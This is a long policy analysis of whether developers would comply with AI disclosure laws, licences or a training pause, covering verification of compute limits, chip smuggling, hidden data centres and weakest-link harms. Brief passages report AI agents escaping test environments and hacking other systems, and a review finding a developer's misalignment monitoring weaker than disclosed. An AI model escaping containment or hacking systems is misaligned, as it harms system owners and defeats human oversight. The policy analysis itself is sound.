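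By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It plans to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Reuters on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the attacks would be a gap in the law's coverage; otherwise the Commission may find violations, although an investigation alone doesn't establish any.

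### Filing a report and filing an adequate one

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) graded SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. It argues that the law produces "disclosure of intent", while a regulator needs verified compliance. Even if a company describes a safety test in its framework, runs the test and publishes the result, readers may be unable to tell whether the test was any good.

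METR's reviews of Anthropic are useful here because the company let outsiders see evidence that it had withheld from the public. Anthropic had claimed in a published report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In its October 2026 review, METR tentatively agreed, mainly on the grounds that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

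METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer who only counted published reports would mark this one as complete, and one who also checked its conclusion would probably mark it correct. They would have to examine the evidence to learn that the conclusion could have been wrong without Anthropic noticing.

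A second METR investigation examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published a system card that put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which was consistent with METR's estimate but could easily have been read as a slower rate. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

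Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, saying they could help other developers go faster. The reason is plausible, but it limits what any disclosure law can achieve here, since the public may need facts it shouldn't have in order to check a report. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would partly solve this problem.

These reviews cover one company, which agreed to them, so they can't show whether its reports are better or worse than those of a rival that allowed no outside review. An analyst who rated Anthropic lower because of METR's criticisms, while taking other companies' reports at face value, would be making a mixed comparison.

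### A hiring law that few employers visibly obeyed

New York City has regulated AI software that screens job applicants and staff seeking promotion since July 2023. Employers who use it must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents as a job applicant might. Among 391 employers, they found 18 published audits (about 5%) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3%). These aren't compliance rates, because the law applies only to employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers called the absence of documents "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law,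 using no such software, or using it in a way that it considers exempt.

Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if the law had bound only 20 of the 391 employers, but 9% if it had bound 200.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on New York City's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. A compliance forecast based on the city's figures would have been far too high, as with the American air pollution records that classed almost everyone as compliant.

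New York's employers are a poor stand-in for frontier developers, because there are thousands of employers, most get little press attention, and the fines for breaking the hiring law are small. But under SB 53, as under the hiring law, outsiders have trouble telling whether a company is covered. They usually don't know how much computation a developer used, so a company that published nothing could say that its model was too small for the law to apply.

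### The order of 12 June 2026

The clearest case of compliance came from an order to Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Officials feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services would obtain the models and use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

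The order was formally a licensing rule, but in practice it stopped everybody, because Anthropic said it had no way to block only foreigners at such short notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and was disabling both models for all customers. Amazon's cloud business said that Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in all regions (LBC, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had set his computer to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

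Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The order's legal basis was also open to question. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department often sends private letters of this type about chip exports, but that none had been this broad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether the government can control who merely uses a model. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

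On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence for Mythos 5.

A 100% compliance rate leaves out that Anthropic did more than the order required, which meant Americans who were free to use the models lost them as well. It also leaves out that the order covered only two models. If Anthropic was right that rival models had the same abilities, a foreign spy could have switched to one of those. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir uses the episode as evidence that a pause can't work, because knowledge that has spread can't be called back. The episode is better evidence that stopping one company may achieve little if its rivals can do the same thing. A pause that applied to every developer would not have that particular gap.

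The order is also weak evidence about compliance with a training pause. Anthropic's customers would have known within minutes if it had ignored the order, but they can't see a training run. The company also expected to get its models back soon, and it did within weeks. It would have much more to gain by evading a halt that lasted for years.

### Models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This affects every law based on a count of operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these models included some that set new performance records. In March 2025 the management scholar Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not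 a 10^26 model but that future ones would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025). Better training methods seem to have made many of the 2026 models more capable without taking their training above 10^26 operations.

Comparing Kaplan's statement with California's threshold requires knowing that both count the same operations. SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and other modifications. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that the company's figure also includes the later stages. The two therefore seem to match, and most of the year's Claude models fall below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply there, thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well be above it.

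SB 53 counts every operation equally, but chips typically perform about twice as many operations in the same time when the numbers they work with are half as long. A developer could therefore use the same chips for the same number of days to do either 1.5 × 10^26 operations with short numbers, which is above the threshold, or about 0.75 × 10^26 operations with numbers twice as long, which is below it.

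Under the law, anyone who has started to train even one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and must publish a framework if it has enough revenue. But it only has to report on new models that are above that threshold. If a company releases ten models in a year, three of them above the threshold, and reports fully on those three, it has complied 100% with the reporting requirement even though its reports cover only 30% of the models it released.

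McCandlish accepts that the threshold is too high. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he said relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently than its rivals.

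The European law already sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. It counts all the computation that goes into training, and the Commission's guidance includes the computation used to generate artificial training data. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as risky because of what it can do. These features make the law much less likely to miss a capable model, but the threshold will become outdated. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as MIRI's treaty proposal suggests, then in a little over two years developers could use fewer than 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 would last about two years longer.

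Thresholds based on other measurements can fail in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A loss limit that allowed the first model would have allowed the other two, or nearly so, because the improvement came from later training. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers to do more of this later training, which has its own dangers. Anthropic would prefer limits that combine several measures, such as what the finished model can do and whether it can escape monitoring.

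### Easy rules and demanding ones

A high compliance rate can mean that a rule works or that it requires little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) raised this problem for treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* Other scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, had observed that states obey most of their treaties most of the time, usually without threat of punishment. They attributed many violations to unclear wording or a lack of capacity, and concluded that states should manage these problems and worry less about penalties.

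Downs and his co-authors replied that states may obey because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives each member more to gain by cheating, so the others must threaten a larger punishment to deter cheating. States that can't arrange such a punishment tend to settle for a shallower agreement, which they then obey. The record of compliance looks good partly because the treaties that states would have broken never came into force.

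The compliance rate doesn't measure how much safety testing a law adds. If ten developers each spend $10 million a year on safety tests, a law requiring $9 million gets 100% compliance and adds nothing. If the law instead requires $30 million, and four developers raise their spending to meet it while the other six ignore it, compliance is only 40%, but spending on tests rises by $80 million a year.

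American AI laws fit this account fairly well. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed and the ones close to industry practice passed. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which was probably the deepest commitment discussed here. But the Chayeses' account also fits some of the record. Midas and OpenAI disagree about what a document requires, and New York's employers may not have known whether the hiring law applied to them. Clearer drafting would help in both cases, whatever the size of the fine.

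Demanding rules can work. Downs and his co-authors argued that deep agreements need stronger enforcement, not that they are hopeless. The June order was demanding, and Anthropic obeyed it within hours. The order had the power of the federal government behind it, and customers would have noticed a violation. The company's reason for dropping its promise to pause was that rivals would carry on, and a law that also bound those rivals would at least weaken that reason.

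The record therefore supports different forecasts for a licence's different duties. Large developers would probably apply for licences and send in the required documents, since they already publish similar ones. METR's reviews give less reason to expect that the documents would be adequate without outside checks. Nothing in the record shows how companies would respond to a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days with rivals close behind. The nearest case is Anthropic's voluntary delay, which is shorter and only partial.

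Suppose 95% of developers file, 70% of those who file give an adequate account, and half of those who give one also wait for the full period. About 33% of developers would then comply with the whole licence, while about 67% would comply with a disclosure law that requires the same account but no wait. An analyst who used the 95% filing rate for disclosure and the 33% for the licence would be comparing filing alone under one rule with full compliance under the other. The filing rate has some evidence behind it, but the 50% for waiting is a guess, and a forecast of compliance with a pause would depend almost entirely on that guess.

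## Whether violations of a pause or a licence would be found

To use Becker's formula to forecast compliance, an analyst needs a figure for the chance that a violator is caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies similar reasoning to AI agreements and concludes that checks can deter cheating without being perfect. Nobody has measured the chance of being caught for AI training, because no international inspectorate for it exists yet. But researchers have estimated parts of it, and the record of American controls on chip exports is a fairly close comparison.

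### What inspectors would have to see

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide inspectors' work into three jobs: checking what known chips are doing, following new chips from the factory to a known site, and finding chips that nobody has declared. They reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the attention went to known chips, though they expect the search for undeclared ones to fail first.

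New chips look the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher guessed that about three factories produce all the processors, so inspectors could count what leaves them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, and that governments could halt production if it didn't. They considered only whether it is technically possible, not the legal and commercial obstacles.

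*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of check on known chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that log their work, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use, combined with rerunning part of the declared work to see if the results match. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and spying by intelligence agencies. In principle, each could catch violations without the others.

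The checks that rely on people are closest to ready, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these checks would work. A whistleblower programme, for example, works only if someone who knows about the violation is willing to report it. The technical checks still need substantial research, and Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get round them until it is done.

Some of that research is under way. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes two companies' tools. Lucid Computing is writing software that runs in a protected part of a chip and gives a yes or no answer on whether the chip is training a model. Amodo Design reruns parts of a data centre's work and compares the outputs. Neither tool can find a hidden data centre, and both need the inspected party's cooperation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026)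 proposes recording everything that passes through a cluster's cables. A demonstration device might cost no more than a small team of engineers for a few months.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, July 2025) said that governments could check rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, in Somerville, 2026) said that the tools were still not ready to deploy on 1 December 2026. David is not an expert, but he sensibly concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres turn back on.

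Advocates of a pause therefore have to choose between easier verification and continued use of existing models. Inspectors can already confirm that a data centre at a known site has no power. Under MIRI's draft treaty, which lets people go on using existing models, inspectors would have to confirm that a running data centre is answering questions and not training. An analyst who assumes that a pause can be verified as reliably as a shutdown should also count the losses a shutdown would cause.

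Inspectors could also regularly interview technical staff at the top AI companies. Scher counts one or two thousand of them, and perhaps 100,000 people if hardware firms and others are included. But he isn't sure that anyone could verify a ban on research. Verification would get harder once AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would then have to know what people were asking the models to do. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research suggests that this problem could arise soon.

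### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Researchers already use satellites to track the growth of AI data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match what was on the ground.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch only looked for large sites, so this figure is not a detection rate. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, though this doesn't establish where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace the owners of much of the rest, leaving something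 like a million chips unaccounted for.

How easily satellites can find a site depends mostly on its cooling equipment:

| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Can satellites pick it out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on such a small building | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Doubtful |
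| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

In a small test, the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their cut-off of 10,000 H100s rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The cut-off also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, they can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

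Electricity records help with large sites too. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of those.

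The most direct estimate of how much might escape detection comes from AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check on each other. *Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% range assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. *Plan A* also says that members of the team had different intuitions and that they remain very uncertain.

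Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Even the other 1% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 200,000, enough for twenty sites of 10,000 each.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites assessments by the International Atomic Energy Agency that put the probability of detection by nuclear inspectors at around 90%. Nobody can yet defend a comparable figure for an AI pause.

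### The record of chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch used two methods to reach this figure. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. For the first method, Epoch adjusted that number for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a middle estimate of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave 700,000.

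The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of it, with a middle value of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and a million at 10%.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

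Investigators have often learned of the smuggling after the chips had gone. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch notes that the American government put a hold on shipments to that company long before the indictment made the allegations public. One $120 million order was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia to check that the equipment was properly installed, yet the order's 2,400 chips are on Epoch's list of alleged smuggling. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) says that exporters must already trace buyers down the supply chain, but that gaps remain in how officials enforce this on resellers and distributors.

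Simply counting chips has worked better. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators can start from that gap, though it doesn't prove that the other 50,000 went to China.

Chinese companies could also legally use banned chips by renting them in data centres abroad. Epoch leaves this out of its estimate because the rules generally did not cover it. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

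The new remote-access rule has been in force for about two weeks, so it has no record yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) pointed out in February that restricting remote access means managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time, whereas earlier controls only had to block shipments. This work is closer to what inspectors would do under a pause, so the rule's first year should be a better test than the smuggling figures.

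### What smuggling says about a pause

The record of chip smuggling weakens the case for any plan that relies on keeping chips away from people who want them. Epoch estimates that enough chips were smuggled to fill more than 41,000 clusters of 16 H100s, the largest size that MIRI's draft treaty would leave uninspected. Many of these chips have false paperwork or none, so if a pause began now, there would already be a large stock of chips that no register could account for.

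In other ways the comparison is unfair to a pause. Chip controls are one-sided, and selling the banned chips is not a crime in China, whereas under a treaty the Chinese government would have promised to help find them. A smuggler also only has to get the chips past the controls once, because the buyer can then run them openly. Under a pause, someone training on undeclared chips would have to hide the site, including its power use and staff, for as long as the training lasted.

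The smuggling record could also make violations seem easier to detect than they would be. The smugglers in Epoch's list are mostly dealers and front companies, and one was a college student. A government that decided to break a treaty would have far more control over what foreigners could see on its territory. The record is therefore a reasonable guide to what private companies and criminals would do under a pause, but a poor guide to what a member state would do.

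The 25% figure should not be carried over either. It is the share of smuggled computing power found so far, not the chance of finding a particular project, let alone of finding it in time.

### Cheaper training and smaller sites

Hidden training will probably get harder to find because it will need fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The table gives the time this run would take at three sizes of site, assuming each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its top speed.

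| H100s at the site | Now | In one year | In two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 16 months | 80 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 13 years | 2 years |

Today, a run of this size is impractical at any site too small for satellites to detect. In two years, it would take less than three months at a site of 1,000 H100s, which could be mistaken for a supermarket. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds a year, the slower rate that MIRI cites, the run would take about eleven months at the same site. Both estimates depend on the hidden project learning about the better methods, which might not happen if a pause stopped people from publishing them.

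MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations is already low enough to make violations hard to detect, because 1,000 H100s would reach it in about a month. MIRI chose a low limit to keep a wide margin of safety, but the lower a limit is, the harder it is for inspectors to tell whether anyone has broken it.

One reply is that frontier work still needs large clusters. Companies use better algorithms, along with more chips, to build stronger models rather than to rebuild last year's model on fewer chips, so a hidden site of 1,000 H100s would fall ever further behind. This reply works well for a licence, which is mainly concerned with the newest and strongest models. Kaplan's statement that most of 2026's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations weakens it slightly, though even half that amount would occupy 10,000 H100s for nearly five months. The reply works less well for a global halt. If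 nobody is openly moving ahead, a hidden project could be a threat even if it is behind where the frontier would have been, as long as it can reach a dangerous level. Reaching that level takes less computation each year.

Governments can also lower the limits as algorithms improve. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would let a technical body change them immediately when waiting would be dangerous. The change would last for 30 days unless the treaty's council objected. Lowering the limits keeps the rule relevant but gives inspectors more work. On the estimates above, moving the threshold from 10 megawatts to 0.1 would give them 8 to 90 times as many data centres to consider, and satellites can't distinguish the extra ones.

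If MIRI's proposed research ban worked, it would slow progress in algorithms, so hidden sites would still be large enough to find. But checking compliance with the ban would depend mostly on interviews, auditors and informers.

### Finding out in time

Arms control holds verification to a stricter standard than finding violations eventually. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, say that ideal methods give reliable warnings before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this standard to AI. If inspectors discover a banned training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to be a warning. The government can't be sure of finding every copy, whereas it could dismantle an illegal missile.

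The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 largely met the standard while its inspectors were in place. According to AMC Insights (2026), thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by their neutron signatures, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026).

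These inspectors also had time to find violations, because one illegal missile would not have changed the balance of power. Catching the fifth or the tenth would still have been soon enough. The treaty worked less well after the inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also failed to ensure that violations were found. It has no standing inspection system, partly because, as Daley explains, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and partly because governments disagreed about commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated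 meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force.

That programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its first senior defector did not reach the West until 1989. This is a strong reason to doubt that whistleblowers would make up for weak technical checks. A hidden AI project might need only a few hundred people, and its government could choose them for their loyalty.

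A cluster of thousands of chips for training AI is a large, fixed object, like a missile silo, but it can do both banned and permitted work, as a fermenter can. Help Net Security argues that AI gives off no physical signal comparable to a missile's neutrons. That is correct for the question it addresses, which is how a military model will behave. Limits on the size of training runs are easier to check, because large runs need chips and power.

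A shortage of chips would slow a hidden project, giving inspectors more time to find it before it finishes. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that cutting the computing power for research to a tenth makes rapid AI progress six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. With a sixfold slowdown, work that would take six months in the open would take three years in a hidden project with a tenth of the computing power.

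Suppose inspectors and spies have a 5% chance of discovering a hidden project in any month. They would find a six-month project 26% of the time and a three-year one 84% of the time. If governments then need three months to agree on a response and stop the work, the chances of finding the project in time fall to 14% and 82%. The 5% is invented, but it is the same for both projects, so the difference comes entirely from their length. Cheaper training would therefore make detection harder, both by making sites smaller and by giving inspectors less time to look.

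The inspectors also have to keep their access. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A by citing its authors' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is the same every year, the chance of this during a three-year project is about 18%.

How much doubt to accept is partly a political question. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each was a judgment about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate. He expects the same argument over AI, where inspectors who learn enough to be sure that a run was legal may also learn how a rival's best laboratory works. Governments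 will restrict access to protect such secrets, which will leave more doubt, and opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand more access.

### The same test for a licence and for no new rule

A licensing office would have an easier search than treaty inspectors. It would oversee a few large companies in its own country, whose main data centres are well known, and it could demand their records. Hidden buildings would matter less than hidden activity inside known ones:

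| Violation of a licence | What would reveal it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing an unlicensed model | Anyone who uses it | The same day |
| Training without permission at a known site | Chip records, or evaluators inside the company | During the run, if the checks are already in place |
| Using a new model internally during a compulsory wait | Evaluators or staff | Possibly after the wait is over |
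| Leaving a bad result out of a report | Repeated tests or a whistleblower | Possibly never |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that officials could check the first two by matching every public model to a training run they have verified. A model with no match would point to a secret run, but this check wouldn't catch a company that kept the model for itself. A breach of Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is that kind of violation, and an inspector who finds it in the fourth month has missed the whole period. Satellites don't help, since a data centre looks the same from above whether or not its owner has permission. Detecting breaches of these duties depends mostly on the evaluators inside each company, so a forecast that assumes a licence without them should put the chance of timely detection much lower.

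Without a new rule, secret AI work usually isn't a violation, so an inspector would have nothing to find. The public learns about it when a company discloses it or something goes wrong, as with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Intelligence agencies would keep watching foreign laboratories, but no treaty would require anyone to declare a data centre or admit inspectors.

A pause would make some secret projects easier to notice. If most large clusters had been switched off, one still running would need an explanation. In an open race, that cluster would be in one of several hundred busy data centres, and a government could run a large secret project in any of them without hiding the building.

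## What happens when some developers comply and others do not

Even if a government could perfectly forecast the compliance rate, it could not work out from that alone how much harm a rule would prevent. If nine developers out of ten comply, the rule might prevent nine-tenths of the harm, nearly all of it, or none, depending on who the tenth developer is, what kind of harm is at stake, and how the other nine respond.

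### Three ways harm can depend on compliance

Some harms fall roughly in proportion to compliance. For example, if each developer's chatbot gives some users bad medical advice, every developer that adopts a required test protects its own users from it, whatever the others do.

Other harms fall only once enough developers comply. Suppose security teams can fix 30 software flaws a week, and ten careless developers each make a model that helps attackers find 10 flaws a week. If six developers add safeguards, attackers still find 40 a week and the backlog grows. If a seventh adds them, attackers find 30 and the teams can keep up.

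A single violator can also cause some harms alone. The classic example, which *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* takes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, is an island whose residents build dykes against the sea. If nine families build theirs three metres high and the tenth builds only one metre high, a two-metre flood reaches everybody. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

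In *All It Takes Is One*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange tested how people handle such problems by putting players in groups of ten, giving each player 20 tokens, and charging everyone €15 if the group fell short of what was required. In some groups only the total mattered, while in others, the weakest-link groups, every player had to contribute enough. The weakest-link groups did very well when players knew exactly how much was enough, but almost always failed when they knew only a range. The same uncertainty made no significant difference in the other groups, where generous players could make up for those who gave little. Non-binding pledges improved the chances of success.

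Nobody knows how much precaution is enough to control a superintelligence, so the discouraging result is probably the relevant one for loss of control. But the players were students making a single decision for small sums, and they could not inspect or punish one another.

Accidents fall roughly in proportion to compliance, because each developer's mistakes mainly hurt its own customers. Misuse depends more on the developer with the poorest safeguards, since a determined attacker needs only one suitable model and can switch to that developer's. Less determined attackers may give up when their usual model refuses to help. Loss of control could also start with one system, but only if it is capable enough. The table gives a rough judgement for each option.

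| | Accidents | Misuse | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | In step | One capable new model is enough for attackers | One capable violator can undo the rest, after a delay |
| Licensing | In step | One capable unlicensed model is enough for attackers | One violator near the frontier can undo the rest |
| Disclosure | In step | Threshold: defenders need reports on most of the models attackers use | One honest report can warn everyone about a shared flaw |
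| No new rule | In step with each company's care | One careless company is enough for attackers | One careless company near the frontier is enough |

Disclosure is unusual because a single developer that complies can sometimes provide most of the benefit. If all ten developers' models share a dangerous flaw, the first honest report is far more useful than the tenth. This is one reason to expect disclosure to lose less of its benefit than a pause when compliance is poor, as assumed in the invented profiles of the four options.

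### Nine developers out of ten

Consider an invented industry of ten developers with 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1% of its computing power. If one of them disobeys a rule, the compliance rate is 90%, whichever one it is. An analyst can instead weight compliance by capability, using computing power as a rough stand-in:

effective compliance rate = computing power of the developers that comply ÷ computing power of all ten.

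The effective rate is 99% if only the smallest developer disobeys and 60% if only the leading developer does. Suppose the rule would prevent 100 units of harm if all ten developers obeyed. In the threshold case, suppose also that it prevents no harm until the effective rate passes 75%.

| How harm depends on compliance | Smallest developer disobeys | Leader disobeys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In step with the effective rate | 99 prevented | 60 prevented |
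| Threshold at 75% | 100 prevented | 0 prevented |
| One violator can undo the rest | 0 prevented | 0 prevented |

An analyst who multiplied 100 units by the ordinary compliance rate would predict 90 in all six cells and be wrong in every one.

An analyst who does not know which developer will disobey can average over the possibilities. The effective rate averages 90% if every developer is equally likely to be the violator, and 77% if a developer's chance is proportional to its computing power.

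The bottom row is probably too pessimistic about the smallest developer, which may not yet be able to build a dangerous model. It has a fortieth of the leader's computing power, but if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, it could match the leader's present models in about two years. In this example, a law that exempts small developers would need lower thresholds by then, unless the better methods stayed secret.

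Weighting developers by computing power is also wrong for some harms. Accidents depend more on how many people use a model. For misuse, a small developer whose model anyone can download and alter might matter more than the leading developer.

### Who the tenth developer is likely to be

Becker's formula predicts that the violators will be the developers with the most to lose by obeying. Who they are depends on the rule. A pause keeps the leader ahead and stops other companies from overtaking it, so the companies just behind the leader are probably the most tempted to cheat. Under a licence, the leader has the most to lose, because its models are the ones that need permission and its rivals can catch up while it waits. Under a disclosure law, the most likely violator is whichever company has bad news to report.

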